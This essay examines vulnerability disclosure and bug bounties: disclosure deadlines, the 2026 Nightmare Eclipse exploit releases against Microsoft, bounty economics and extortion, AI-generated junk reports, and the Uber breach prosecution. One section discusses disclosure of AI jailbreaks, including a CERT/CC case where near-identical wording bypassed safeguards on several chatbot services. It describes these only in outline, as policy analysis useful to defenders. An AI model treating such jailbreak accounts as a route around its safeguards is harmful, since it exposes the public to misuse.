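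The raw data show less clearly that published flaws get fixed sooner. Shape of Code (2016), a blog, plotted data from the study covering 2001 to 2003 and found that the curves did not support this popular belief. One possible reason is that finders handle the worst flaws privately and vendors fix those quickly anyway, which leaves more of the less urgent flaws in the published group. The study's estimate therefore depends on how well its model adjusts for such differences. The estimate also measures the effect of publication, not the effect of expecting it. If a vendor patches a flaw the day before a deadline, the flaw counts as undisclosed, so the comparison may miss part of what deadlines achieve.

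Google Project Zero has evidence on deadlines themselves, though the team is assessing its own policy and has no control group. For more than a decade, its researchers had tried letting vendors choose the timetable, but many fixes took over six months and some never came. Of 1,927 flaws reported under the deadline between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 in the grace period, a total of 96.9%. One vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years. The team acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over those with no deadline, so part of the improvement may have come from delaying fixes for other finders.

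A shorter deadline is not always better. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models the choice of deadline mathematically, starting from the premise that the length of the protected period affects both the speed and quality of the patch.

The harm from publishing depends heavily on what the finder publishes. Project Zero argues that releasing a few unfixed flaws barely helps attackers, because its reports usually cover only one of the flaws that a real attack needs. Anyone able to build the rest of the attack could probably find a substitute for that flaw. This is a reasonable defence of Project Zero's reports, but it does not apply to finders who release a working attack.

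### The Microsoft dispute of 2026

On 2 April 2026, someone using the name Nightmare Eclipse published a flaw in Microsoft Defender, the security software built into Windows, along with working code to exploit it. Five more Microsoft flaws followed within two months. Lyons (2026) reported in *Microsoft 0-day feud escalates as researcher threatens another exploit dump* that attackers had begun using three of the six soon after publication. The other three still had no fix in late May.

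Microsoft wrote in *A shared responsibility* (2026) that nobody had shared the details with it beforehand and that releasing attack code for unpatched flaws is "never justifiable". It added that its Digital Crimes Unit would continue bringing cases against attackers and "those that enable their criminal activity". Many security researchers took this as a threat against the finder.

Simpson (2026), in *Accusation, Trust, and the Future of Vulnerability Disclosure*, writes that the finder claimed to have reported the flaws before publishing them. In a post that Lyons quoted, the finder accused Microsoft of deleting the account used for those reports, paying nothing for them and responding with insults to requests to talk. The finder also threatened worse on 14 July: "I will make sure your bones are shattered that day." Microsoft did not answer Lyons's questions about the account. Dustin Childs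 of the Zero Day Initiative, who had worked in Microsoft security for about seven years, thought it bold to accuse someone of breaking disclosure rules without showing any of the correspondence.

Microsoft later clarified that it did not intend to pursue people for conducting or publishing security research, though it might still work with the police where someone broke the law and harmed customers. Simpson, a former federal prosecutor, thought the company should have made that distinction from the start. He cited a US government survey in which 60% of researchers named the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor. Krebs on Security's *A Record Breaking Patch Tuesday for June 2026* (2026) noted that Microsoft released fixes in June for what appeared to be two of the six flaws.

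In September the finder identified himself as Abdelhamid Naceri, a former member of Microsoft's security response team in Germany. By his account, summarised in *Windows Zero-Days* (Burnel, 2026), Microsoft dismissed him after accusing him of sharing information about a flaw with outsiders, but never told him which flaw or which outsiders. He turned down a settlement of €55,000 plus a year's salary, sued, and lost almost completely. "They fired me for no reason, it was never about the bounties," he wrote. Microsoft had not publicly responded to this account when Burnel published it.

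By then Naceri had released ten Windows exploits in five months, nearly always within hours of Microsoft's monthly security update, so the wait for the next update was as long as possible. He had also targeted the products of three other companies that had no obvious part in his dismissal, as *Nightmare Eclipse Drops CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Avast Zero-Day Exploits* (Arghire, 2026) reported. He kept releasing exploits after revealing his identity. *Nightmare Eclipse Drops New Microsoft Defender Exploit After Revealing Identity* (Kovacs, 2026) covered one later release, and *Nightmare Eclipse Drops Windows Zero-Day Exploit 'SignDrop'* (Arghire, 2026) covered another on 13 November.

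### Retaliation without a demand

On the public record, Naceri's campaign was not extortion. Both the US and the English offences require an attempt to get something, and he does not appear to have offered to stop in return for anything. His warning about 14 July was a threat, but he attached no condition that Microsoft could meet.

If he had instead written "give me my job back or the next one comes out on Tuesday", he would have made a demand, and a job could well count as a thing of value. His grievance probably would not have given him a claim of right, because a court had already upheld the dismissal and releasing attack code does not show that an employer acted unfairly.

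Other laws may still apply to retaliation. Microsoft's reference to people who "enable" crime suggests possible liability for helping attackers, and a former employee may owe duties of confidentiality. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft hits out over irresponsible vulnerability disclosure* reported that some people saw Naceri as a malicious actor and others as a kind of Robin Hood.

The comparison with Robin Hood is generous, since much of the harm fell on Windows users. If Microsoft's account is right, it had no chance to protect them before the code came out. Project Zero's deadlines can also expose users, but only after the vendor has had time to prevent it. The field therefore expects a finder to give the company a fair chance to fix the flaw before publishing, even if the finder asks for no money.

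### Deadlines for jailbreaks

A deadline works best when both sides can tell whether the developer has met it. With a software bug they usually can, because they can check whether the patch closes the hole. But if the woman reports her jailbreak, the company might block her exact text by Tuesday and find on Wednesday that a reworded version gets through.

Developers and finders also disagree about how much repair is possible. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, quote Google's view that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If they are right, a deadline could reasonably cover the class as well as the submitted text. Either way, it would help both sides to agree at the start on a test of the repair, such as a set of reworded jailbreaks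 that must also fail. Without one, nothing stops the company from declaring the flaw fixed within an hour or the finder from rejecting every repair.

Some of Project Zero's rules fit jailbreaks poorly. The 30 days for installing a patch are mostly unnecessary when a developer runs the model on its own servers, because an update reaches every user at once. If the developer has released the model for download, it cannot update the copies people already have, so no waiting period will protect those copies. Publishing at once when a vendor declines to act is also riskier for jailbreaks than for software bugs. A company's customers can sometimes work around a software bug, but the public cannot install anything to protect themselves from a stranger who uses a jailbroken chatbot to plan an attack.

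*Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes a case in which CERT/CC had to deal with several developers at once. Two finders had each reported a jailbreak, one affecting eight well-known AI services and the other affecting seven of those eight. CERT/CC rated each as low severity on its own, but considered the risk greater because nearly identical wording worked on so many systems.

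CERT/CC notified five developers on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, then published on 25 April. The first five therefore had 50 days, close to the usual 45, while Meta had 38 and X had 17. CERT/CC listed no notification date for Microsoft, whose Copilot was among the affected services. A single publication date can thus give companies with the same flaw very different amounts of notice. Waiting until every company has had the full period would be fairer to them, but it would leave the public uninformed for longer and increase the risk of a leak.

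The responses did little to clarify when the work was done. CERT/CC wrote that various developers had changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but the only company statement it published came from DeepSeek. DeepSeek called the report a traditional jailbreak rather than an architectural flaw, and promised to keep improving its protections. CERT/CC listed the status of the other six companies as unknown, so readers could not tell which of them had fixed what.

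CERT/CC described the jailbreaks in outline without printing ready-to-use text. This suggests how a deadline could work for a serious jailbreak. On the agreed date, the finder discloses that it exists, how serious it is, which developers she told and how they responded. She keeps the working text private for as long as it remains dangerous. The companies still face public pressure to act, and strangers learn much less that they could misuse.

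A jailbreak that works on several companies' models also makes paid silence more harmful. If one developer pays the woman to tell nobody else, its competitors may never learn that their models have the same flaw. Even an honest payment for her work could have that effect if the contract forbids her to warn them.

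## How bounty programs replace bargaining with a posted price

Buying a flaw is awkward even when both sides are honest. In a 1962 essay on invention, the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a buyer cannot judge what a piece of information is worth until he has it, and that once he has it he no longer needs to pay. The woman who wants $50,000 for her undisclosed jailbreak has this problem. Until the company sees her text, it can't tell whether the jailbreak works or whether its own testers have already found it. If she sends the text as proof, the company can block the jailbreak without paying her.

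She could offer a partial proof. The company might pick ten forbidden questions and ask her to send back the chatbot's answers. That would show that the jailbreak works, but not that it is new. If she used her ordinary account, the company might also be able to find the jailbreak's text in its own records. The flaw stays open while they negotiate, and with every impressive demonstration the company sees again what she could do if the talks fail, so her offer to sell can start to feel like a threat even if she hasn't made one.

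Bounty programs avoid much of this by setting the price before the finder has anything to sell.

### How a program gets around the paradox

The company commits itself first by publishing what it will pay for and how much. The finder then hands over everything she has, and the two sides can only argue about whether her report fits the description. Google's main program publishes a table of maximum rewards, sorted by the type of flaw and how sensitive the affected product is. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) explain in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* that Google's reviewers decide the actual payment and may add or subtract money for factors such as the quality of the report. The finder still depends on the reviewers' judgement, but both sides can argue from the same table.

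The finder reports the flaw before the company pays, which protects the company but puts the finder at risk. A dishonest company could call her report invalid, fix the flaw quietly and pay nothing. The program's published terms help her, because they give her a claim of right that an uninvited seller lacks. Programs also have procedures that make cheating harder.

One is outside triage, in which a bounty platform's staff check the report. They don't save their own employer money by rejecting it, but they aren't fully independent, because the company is the platform's customer.

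Programs also need a rule for duplicates, or two friends could sell the same flaw twice. As of July 2024, OpenAI's rules gave credit only to the first person to report a unique flaw that led to a change in its code or configuration. Under such rules, the longer a company leaves a flaw open, the more likely it is that someone else will spend days finding it and earn nothing, as Sridhar and Ng (2021) note in *Hacking for good*. A finder whose report the company rejects as a duplicate may also be unable to check that the earlier report exists. The curl project, which makes free software for transferring data over the internet, deals with this by publishing every report after handling it, whether or not the report was correct. Its founder, Stenberg (2026), lists such publication in *curl security moves again* among the things he wants from any reporting system.

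Finders who think a company has underpaid them can appeal. HackerOne's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* tells them to contact its mediation team if a bounty differs from the company's published table. Some people try customer support instead. The software company GitLab has a template reply for them, *Redirecting bug bounty / vulnerability report disputes to HackerOne*, which explains that support staff cannot overrule a triage decision and directs them back to HackerOne.

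Outside triage also lets more people see a flaw before anyone has paid for it. On 22 June 2022, a HackerOne customer asked the platform to investigate a report that had arrived by another route and closely matched an earlier one. Duplicates are common, but the customer doubted that this was a coincidence, according to The Stack (2022). HackerOne discovered that one of its employees, who had been able to read finders' reports since 4 April, was sending them to customers under the alias "rzlr".

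TechTarget reported that the employee had contacted seven customers, and Vumetric's *Rogue HackerOne employee steals bug reports to sell on the side* (2022) says the employee collected bounties in a handful of cases. GBHackers reported that the employee had used intimidating language. HackerOne dismissed the employee. Finders had trusted the platform with information they had not yet been paid for, and the theft was harder to notice because duplicate reports are common. HackerOne's present rules forbid finders to contact customers outside approved channels, so a message sent any other way now looks suspicious from the start.

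### Rules against threats

A finder who joins a program also gives up some ways of pressing for payment. Under OpenAI's 2024 rules, disclosure "must be unconditional" and finders could not use "extortion, threats, or other tactics to elicit a response under duress". A finder who broke this rule lost her safe harbour. OpenAI's web page on reporting security incidents also requires people to share what they know without conditions.

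The rule that disclosure be "unconditional" is stricter than the law of extortion. The woman's offer to sell her jailbreak for $50,000 was probably lawful, but it would break this rule because she wouldn't send the text until the company agreed to pay. Her email announcing publication in 90 days would have broken OpenAI's confidentiality rule, because OpenAI aimed, but did not promise, to allow publication within 90 days.

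OpenAI explained that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and it directed people who found jailbreaks to a separate form that carried no reward. It might occasionally reward academic work, and it extended safe harbour to research on such issues if the finder followed its policy. A person with a jailbreak therefore had to obey the policy's ban on threats to keep her legal protection, but usually had no posted price to rely on.

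HackerOne's rules apply across the many companies that use its platform. The section on publishing flaws in its *Code of Conduct* includes the instruction "Never use disclosure as leverage." Extortion or blackmail usually leads to a permanent ban for the first offence, while a finder who harasses someone normally gets a final warning first, and one who is unprofessional can offend five times before a permanent ban.

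HackerOne also counts more things as extortion than a court would. Its *Misconduct* gives the examples of a finder who demands a reward in exchange for the details of a flaw, and one who hints that she has found other flaws and will withhold them until she receives a bounty. Neither has necessarily threatened anyone. HackerOne is concerned that these tactics manipulate the company by withholding information, and that they could lead companies to go back to answering reports with lawyers. Individual companies add their own bans. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, for instance, writes in *Ethics and Bug Bounty Programs* that a submission can never contain threats.

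HackerOne warns finders against writing "I found this bug, and I want $10,000 for it", because the company may wonder what the finder will do if it pays less. This is good advice where the company has published a price list, because a finder who names her own figure is ignoring the list, and the company may reasonably ask why. But if the company has no program, there is no list to follow, and a finder who names a figure may only be answering the obvious question of how much she wants. The same sentence is therefore weaker evidence of bad intent outside a program than inside one.

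The rules also take away legitimate pressure on companies. On HackerOne, a finder needs the company's permission to publish anything about a flaw, even if the company has rejected her report as invalid. She gets a final warning the first time she publishes without permission and a permanent ban the second time. Google's Project Zero team, by contrast, publishes at once when a vendor declines to fix a flaw. A company that wrongly dismisses a report on HackerOne has less to fear than one that dismisses a report from Project Zero, and the finder has to rely on mediation instead. This arrangement is fair only if mediation works and companies pay what they promised.

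### When a threat pays better than a report

A simple model illustrates why reliable payment matters. Its figures are invented, and it assumes the finder cares only about money.

Suppose that she has found a valid flaw. Let *B* be the bounty and *r* the chance that the company pays for a valid report, so that reporting is worth *rB* to her on average. If she threatens the company instead, let *D* be the sum she demands and *q* the chance that the company gives in. Let *c* be the expected cost to her of making the threat, including the risk of prosecution and the bounties she will lose if platforms ban her. Threatening beats reporting when

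*qD* − *c* > *rB*

In this example, a company offers a $25,000 bounty, but the person who found the flaw could instead demand $100,000. The threat has a one-in-five chance of working and an expected cost of $10,000 to the person making it, so it is worth $20,000 minus $10,000, or $10,000. The table compares this with reporting the flaw, then changes one assumption at a time.

| Situation | Value of reporting | Value of threatening | Better choice |
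|---|---|---|---|
| Company pays 60% of valid reports | $15,000 | $10,000 | Report |
| Company pays 30% of valid reports | $7,500 | $10,000 | Threaten |
| Pays 30%, but raises the bounty to $40,000 | $12,000 | $10,000 | Report |
| Pays 30%, but gives in to only one threat in ten | $7,500 | $0 | Report |

With the original bounty, threatening the company becomes more profitable than reporting if the company pays fewer than 40% of valid reports. A company that advertises generous rewards and then rejects good reports on technicalities therefore encourages threats. At a 30% payment rate, it could make reporting the better choice again by raising the bounty above $33,333 or by reducing the chance that it gives in to a threat from 20% to just under 17.5%.

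Real finders can also report first and threaten only if the company refuses to pay. If the threat is as likely to work after the report as before it, this plan is worth $19,000 at the 60% payment rate and $14,500 at the 30% rate, more than either simple strategy. The company would then receive threats from 40% of these finders in the first case and 70% in the second. Unreliable payment still leads to more threats, and they come from people who first did what the company asked.

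A company that has the details first can defend itself against this by starting on the repair. Once it has fixed the flaw, the finder has much less to threaten it with. In the example, a repair that halved the chance of giving in would make the threat worth nothing.

The cost of threatening varies widely from person to person. An estimate of $10,000 is far too low for a security professional with a reputation to protect, while an anonymous sender in a country that is unlikely to extradite him may put it at close to zero. A reliable bounty also doesn't deter someone whose flaw is worthless, since he would earn nothing by reporting it honestly.

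### What higher rewards achieve

Most finders seem to care less about money than the one in the model. Sridhar, of Stanford and Cambridge, and Ng, of HackerOne, studied the platform's programs from August 2014 to January 2020, when the programs received more than 50,000 valid reports. They estimated that the median program's price elasticity of supply, which is the percentage change in the number of reports divided by the percentage change in the reward, was between 0.1 and 0.2. By their main estimate, a program that normally gets four reports a month would get about half a report more each month if it doubled its bounty.

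Sridhar and Ng conclude that money is not these finders' main motive, and that some want experience and a reputation while others may want to help. HackerOne has an interest in telling small companies that modest bounties work, and the study could not account for each flaw's severity. The researchers think they probably underestimated the response to price. They also cite a survey of 1,698 leading HackerOne finders, nearly a quarter of whom had kept a flaw to themselves because the company had no disclosure policy and they feared legal trouble. A safe harbour might have done more than a larger reward to persuade those people to report.

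Google's experience suggests that price matters much more for the most serious flaws. In July 2024 it raised the top reward in its main program from $31,337 to $101,010 but left rewards in the lowest tier unchanged. Wang and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. The elasticity was 0.21 across all flaws, close to the HackerOne figure, but 7.24 for flaws in Google's most sensitive products. The number of these flaws rose from one every three months to more than three a month, while the average payment for them rose from about $7,400 to $16,600.

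Those figures come from roughly six flaws before the change and twenty after it, so the exact elasticity is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 32.4), though the direction is clearer. The researchers found that the higher rewards led experienced finders to look for more valuable flaws and attracted a small group of highly productive newcomers. HackerOne staff had similarly told Sridhar and Ng that beginners care little about price and the best finders care more. A developer that wants protection against rare, severe flaws has reason to put its money into rewards for the most severe flaws, because the finders who can discover them respond to money and also hold the findings that would make a threat most effective.

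Some of these finders can sell instead to exploit brokers, who resell flaws, sometimes to people who want to use them in attacks. In 2019 the broker Zerodium advertised up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone without any action by its owner. Brokers pay such prices for complete, reliable attacks, so most people who find a flaw don't have this option. Those who do can earn far more than a bounty without threatening anyone, but the phone's users remain exposed to attack.

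Buyers with better intentions can also do harm. In *Market for Software Vulnerabilities? Think Again* (2005), Karthik Kannan and Rahul Telang modelled early-warning services such as iDefense and found that an unregulated market almost always served the public worse than unpaid reporting through a body like CERT/CC. The buyer can profit if details leak, because a leak makes its subscribers' protection more valuable. A developer running its own bounty program has no such incentive, since a leak would hurt its customers.

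Price is only one way to influence this market. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* summarises a model the company developed with researchers from MIT and Harvard. They concluded that defenders can reduce attackers' stock of secret flaws more efficiently by rewarding people who build tools for finding flaws. AI has since supplied such tools on a large scale, with mixed results for bounty programs.

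### Beg bounties

Posted prices work because the company can reject a report that does not qualify. Some people ignore the rules and ask for money, often for a trivial problem or one they refuse to describe. Security staff call these requests beg bounties. They are usually just a nuisance, but they can turn into extortion.

Sophos' *the unintended consequences of rewarding beg bounty hunters* reproduces one such exchange. A man named Oliver asked for details of a supposed flaw, and the sender replied, "Give me bounty for my bug". Oliver explained how his team judged severity and asked again. The sender then threatened to leak the company's information on several social networks unless it paid, and went back to begging when that failed.

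The sender's first messages were rude and useless but contained no threat. His later threat to leak was what Sophos calls textbook extortion. That he may have had nothing to leak didn't matter, because the demand itself is the offence.

People like him can profit even if few companies pay. If he sends a thousand emails asking for $200 each, and one company in a hundred pays to be rid of him, he makes $2,000. Each payment for a worthless report makes sending more of these emails more worthwhile. A bounty program gives staff an easy way to refuse, because they can point to its rules and ask for a proper report, but it can't stop the emails.

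### Machine-written reports

AI made it easy to produce reports that look professional, and public programs were already prone to invalid reports. According to Sridhar and Ng, public programs on HackerOne attract 3.5 times as many finders as invitation-only ones, but about ten times as many invalid reports.

Curl's bounty program is the best-known one to be harmed by false reports. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* that curl has perhaps thirty billion installations. The project started the program in April 2019 and paid finders more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. For years, more than 15% of the reports it received described real flaws. In 2025 that share fell below 5% as people sent in AI-written reports of nonexistent flaws, which a handful of volunteers and staff had to disprove one by one.

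Stenberg tried several remedies, according to the Linux news site LWN. He added a form asking whether the reporter had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. People suggested charging a fee for each report, but he decided that international payments would be a burden and that a fee would keep out some people who had found real flaws. He ended the rewards on 31 January 2026.

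By late February the number of reports had dropped substantially. Stenberg wrote in his *Daniel's week* message of 13 March 2026 that no reporter had asked about the missing money. Reports then became more numerous than ever, but also much better. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that the share of confirmed flaws was back at 15% to 16%. By May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024.

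Better AI tools are a more likely cause of the improvement than the end of the bounty, though removing the reward may have discouraged some people who were only guessing. Stenberg ran an informal poll in which people from dozens of projects reported the same rise in quality. One of these projects was Firefox, whose maker has paid bounties since 2004. Other open-source projects that paid for flaws, such as Ruby and Rails, had not seen curl's surge of reports, so money alone cannot explain that surge.

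Whatever the cause, curl found that it could get reports without paying. It had confirmed 81 flaws in 2026 by the time Stenberg wrote *curl on OSS-Scanner*, nearly as many as in almost seven years of bounties. This fits the low elasticities researchers had measured earlier. The result may not carry over to a commercial AI developer, because people who would help a free project for nothing may not do the same for a rich company.

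The new difficulty with the better reports was that people and machines tend to exaggerate a flaw's severity. On 5 November 2026, an Anthropic service that scans open-source code reported 45 supposed vulnerabilities to curl. The project confirmed five and classed another 36 as ordinary bugs. In a bounty program, where severity sets the price, each of those 36 could have led to a dispute over payment.

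Bounty programs have responded to AI-generated reports in different ways. HackerOne lets finders use AI but requires a human to check each finding, and it gives a final warning to anyone caught sending unverified reports in bulk. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (2026) reports that Google now prefers short submissions with concrete proof of the flaw. Google paid a record $17.1 million in 2025 and expected to pay more in 2026. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had funded curl's rewards, stopped taking new reports because AI had produced too many.

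On 1 October 2026, Google also suspended its bounty program for open-source software until 2027. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the "vast majority" of a growing number of automated submissions were invalid. At about the same time, Stenberg said such reports had practically disappeared from curl. The contrast is consistent with the idea that rewards attract junk, but it cannot prove it, because the two programs also have different software and reviewers.

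Floods of reports also make payment less reliable. Tired staff take longer and reject more good reports by mistake, which lowers the chance of payment in the model above. A threat then becomes relatively more attractive to a finder with a real flaw. If the company suspends its program, new finders no longer have a published price to claim. Google kept its promise to people who had already sent in reports and directed others to its remaining programs, but a smaller company may have no other program to offer.

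Curl's maintainers took all of July off from vulnerability reports, as Stenberg (2026) recounts in *What the bliss taught us*. The reports kept coming afterwards, and since 26 October the project has asked finders to post flaws of low or medium severity on its public issue tracker, keeping only the most serious ones private. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers a little more time to exploit minor flaws, but hopes more people will help assess and fix them. The policy also removes one opportunity for extortion, since finders can't demand money to keep quiet about a flaw that curl wants published.

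## A ransom recorded as a bounty: the Uber case

Companies can misuse a bounty program too. In 2016 the ride-hailing company Uber paid $100,000 through its program to two people who had copied the personal records of its drivers. One of them later admitted to extortion, and a jury convicted Uber's security chief, Joseph Sullivan, of concealing what had happened. One issue in his appeal was whether a company can make a break-in lawful by signing an agreement with the intruders afterwards.

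### The break-in and the price

Uber had already suffered a similar breach. In 2014 a hacker found an access key to the company's cloud storage in public code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and used it to download records on tens of thousands of drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, then began investigating how Uber stored data and what it had said about its security. In April 2015, during the inquiry, Uber hired Sullivan, who had prosecuted computer crime for the government and run security at Facebook. On 4 November 2016 he testified to the FTC about Uber's security, including its encryption.

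By then, two more hackers had done much the same thing on a larger scale. Judge McKeown (2025), in *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan*, recounts that in October 2016 they got into Uber's private GitHub account, found the same kind of key, and downloaded the unencrypted names and driver's licence numbers of some 600,000 people.

Ten days after his testimony, Sullivan received an email from someone using a pseudonym who claimed to "have found a major vulnerability". The sender was willing to treat the matter as a bounty but wanted "6 digits", according to Cariello, Swaminathan and Hammonds (2023), in *Opening Brief for Appellant Joseph Sullivan*. That was much more than Uber usually paid, and some of Sullivan's staff felt they were being extorted. In its first 100 days, the public program had paid $345,000 for more than 160 flaws, an average of a little over $2,000 each. The eventual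 payment was more than 40 times that average. However, the program's terms let Uber set rewards "in its sole discretion", so the payment did not break a fixed price list, according to Swaminathan, Waldman and Cariello in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*.

About 25 members of the security team checked the flaw, tried to identify the sender and negotiated. Sullivan kept Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, informed. Kalanick replied that "resources can be flexible" if the team could be certain the sender would treat this as a bounty. If the talks failed, Uber planned to notify the FBI or another part of the government within three days.

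Uber paid the hackers $100,000. In return, they explained the flaw, agreed to delete the data and signed an NDA, at first under pseudonyms. Uber then traced them and had them sign again under their real names: Brandon Glover, a 19-year-old in Florida, and Vasile Mereacre, a 20-year-old in Toronto.

The NDA described the break-in as "research" into "vulnerabilities" and did not mention that the hackers had downloaded Uber's data. Uber also promised not to seek civil or criminal remedies for the activity the hackers had disclosed. A reader who didn't know the facts could have mistaken the contract for ordinary bounty paperwork.

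### What Uber told the FTC

Nobody at Uber told the FTC about the new breach, although it closely resembled the one the agency was investigating. Sullivan's team had noted that he "was just deposed on this specific topic". McKeown writes that Sullivan did not correct earlier statements about encryption and approved new ones, even though the breach had shown that some of the data was unencrypted. Sullivan also falsely told colleagues that he had informed Uber's general counsel, its most senior lawyer.

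Another Uber lawyer, Craig Clark, had to consider state laws that require companies to report data breaches. He reasoned that the incident fell under an exception for a company's "employees" because Uber was cooperating with the hackers. Clark later testified, in exchange for immunity, that Sullivan had directed him to develop a legal theory for not reporting. Cariello and colleagues reply that nobody objected to the analysis at the time.

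Uber replaced Kalanick in 2017. Sullivan told the new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, about the incident but falsely said the hackers had downloaded no data. He also left out the size of the breach and the payment. When Khosrowshahi learned the truth, he fired Sullivan and made the breach public. The FTC withdrew its acceptance of a settlement with Uber and prepared a new one with more reporting duties.

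### The prosecutions

Mereacre pleaded guilty in 2019. In his plea agreement he admitted conspiring to extort money using information taken from a computer without authorisation, an offence under section 1030, the computer-crime law. The judge at Sullivan's trial said both hackers had pleaded guilty.

Sullivan went on trial in September 2022 for obstructing the FTC's proceeding and for misprision of a felony, which means knowing that someone has committed a serious crime and concealing it from the authorities. The jury convicted him of both charges. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but Judge William Orrick sentenced him to three years' probation.

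Orrick did not mean the sentence as a precedent. *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Sauer, Duva and Laing, 2026) quotes his warning that the next person in a similar case would go to prison "even if the defendant had the character of Pope Francis". But he also rejected part of the prosecution's account. *Reply Brief for Petitioner* (Swaminathan, Waldman and Cariello, 2026) reports his view that the NDA "wasn't an act of a coverup" but part of solving the problem, since it had kept the drivers' data from getting out. The two remarks are compatible, because an agreement can protect the people in a stolen database and still be useful to someone who wants to hide the theft.

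### Permission granted afterwards

To convict Sullivan of misprision, the government had to prove that the hackers had committed a felony for him to conceal. It relied mainly on the crime of accessing a computer "without authorization" and obtaining information from it. Nobody claimed that Uber had authorised the hackers' access in October, but Sullivan's lawyers argued that it had done so later, through the agreement.

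They had a serious argument. The computer-crime law resembles trespass law in that the owner of a computer decides who may use it, and the statute does not expressly require permission in advance. Finders often break a program's rules by accident, and it would be harsh if a company that welcomed their help could not authorise their access afterwards. Rob Fletcher, who ran Uber's program and testified for the government, agreed that Uber treated its guidelines as flexible and that it would not be unusual to pay a bounty to someone who had broken them. Clark thought that once Uber treated something as a bounty, the access was "for all intents and purposes" authorised.

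The defence added that nobody except Mereacre had been convicted of unauthorised access after making a bounty agreement with the company. Kalanick had approved the deal, about thirty other people at Uber had known of the incident, and none of them had suggested telling the FTC. During deliberations, the jurors sent the judge a note asking whether Uber could legally extend authorisation after the access had occurred, and he told them to reread their instructions.

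In March 2025 three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected the argument. McKeown, writing for all three, reasoned that because the statute punishes someone who "accesses" a computer "without authorization", a court must ask whether the person had permission at the moment of access. The hackers had none then, and a nondisclosure agreement signed weeks later could not change that.

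She also considered what would follow if companies could change the terms of access retroactively. A company could pay a thief and declare the theft authorised, which would encourage hackers to take data and demand both a ransom and immunity. A company could also use this power against an honest finder. If someone tested a server on Monday under rules that allowed it, and her report embarrassed the company, the company could retroactively withdraw its permission on Tuesday and make her a criminal. Finders would then have little reason to trust any bounty program.

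This is the better reading of the law, because forgiving someone afterward doesn't mean they had permission. A homeowner who decides not to help the police after a burglary still never allowed the burglar into the house. The absence of earlier convictions is also weaker evidence than it seems, because prosecutors would seldom hear of such cases. Agreements like Uber's bind the hackers to secrecy and commit the company not to pursue them.

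The ruling does expose well-meaning finders to legal risk. If a finder strays outside a program's limits, the company's later thanks and payment do not make her earlier access lawful. The Justice Department's policy against charging good-faith researchers should protect most people in that position, but it is only a policy. The judges also left open whether a bounty program can authorise access in advance, although the system of safe harbours depends on the assumption that it can.

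Sullivan also argued that he had at least honestly believed the agreement made the access lawful, and so did not know of any felony. McKeown answered that Sullivan had considered the access unauthorised before the hackers signed, and that a year later he was still calling them "unauthorized" in an email to Khosrowshahi. She also thought that an agreement truly meant to legalise the hack would have described it accurately, whereas this one left out the download.

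In November 2025 the court refused to rehear the case but amended its opinion. It kept its reasoning on authorisation but changed its reasoning on the obstruction charge. Sullivan had argued that the jury should have been required to find that he personally had a duty to tell the FTC. In March the judges had held that the trial court was right to omit this requirement, because he could be guilty of causing Uber to break its own duty. In November they said only that any error was harmless. McKeown reasoned that, on the evidence, no jury could have found that he withheld information to influence the inquiry without also finding that he had caused Uber to withhold it. The court therefore left open whether an employee with no duty to speak can obstruct an inquiry just by staying silent.

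### The Supreme Court petition

In March 2026, Sullivan asked the Supreme Court to take the case (petition No. 25-1082). In the petition, Swaminathan and colleagues asked only whether a jury in an obstruction case must be told to find a "nexus", meaning that the defendant's conduct had the natural and probable effect of obstructing the proceeding and that he knew it. They said federal appeals courts disagreed about this. They did not challenge the ruling on authorisation.

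The government changed its position during the appeal and accepted that the law requires a nexus. Sauer and colleagues argued that the jury instructions had implied this and that the evidence was overwhelming in any case. They cited Sullivan's remark on learning of the breach that "we can't let this get out". Swaminathan and colleagues replied that the FTC had never asked about the bounty program and had acknowledged at trial that it was not particularly relevant to the inquiry. This is a fair point about the program in general, but it is less persuasive about a payment to people who had repeated the breach that prompted the inquiry.

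The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 29 June 2026. Its *Order List* (2026) gives no reasons, and declining to hear a case does not endorse the lower court's decision. The convictions stand, and so does the Ninth Circuit's ruling on authorisation, which binds federal trial courts in the western states.

### Paying and concealing

No court decided that companies must never pay an extortionist, though the case is sometimes read that way. Prosecutors described the $100,000 as a bribe and a ransom, but they used it as evidence of concealment and did not charge Sullivan with a crime for paying it. The extortion laws discussed earlier are aimed at the person who makes the demand or takes the money.

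Khosrowshahi drew the same distinction, testifying that it was "absolutely right to pay money to ensure our customers' data is safe", but that Uber had been wrong not to disclose the breach. If Uber had made the same payment but recorded it accurately and told the FTC promptly, there would have been little basis for either charge against Sullivan. The payment might still have been unwise, because it rewarded a theft and Uber had to trust the hackers to delete the data.

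The Ninth Circuit did not rule on whether the hackers' demand was extortion either. The prosecution had offered the jury two felonies that Sullivan might have concealed: the unauthorised access and a conspiracy to extort. According to Cariello and colleagues, the prosecution stopped defending the verdict on the conspiracy after the trial. They argued that Sullivan could not have known about a conspiracy before he knew who the hackers were or how they were working together. The appeal court upheld the misprision conviction on the unauthorised access alone. The best evidence that the demand was extortion is therefore Mereacre's guilty plea, which does not settle when another finder's demand would be extortion.

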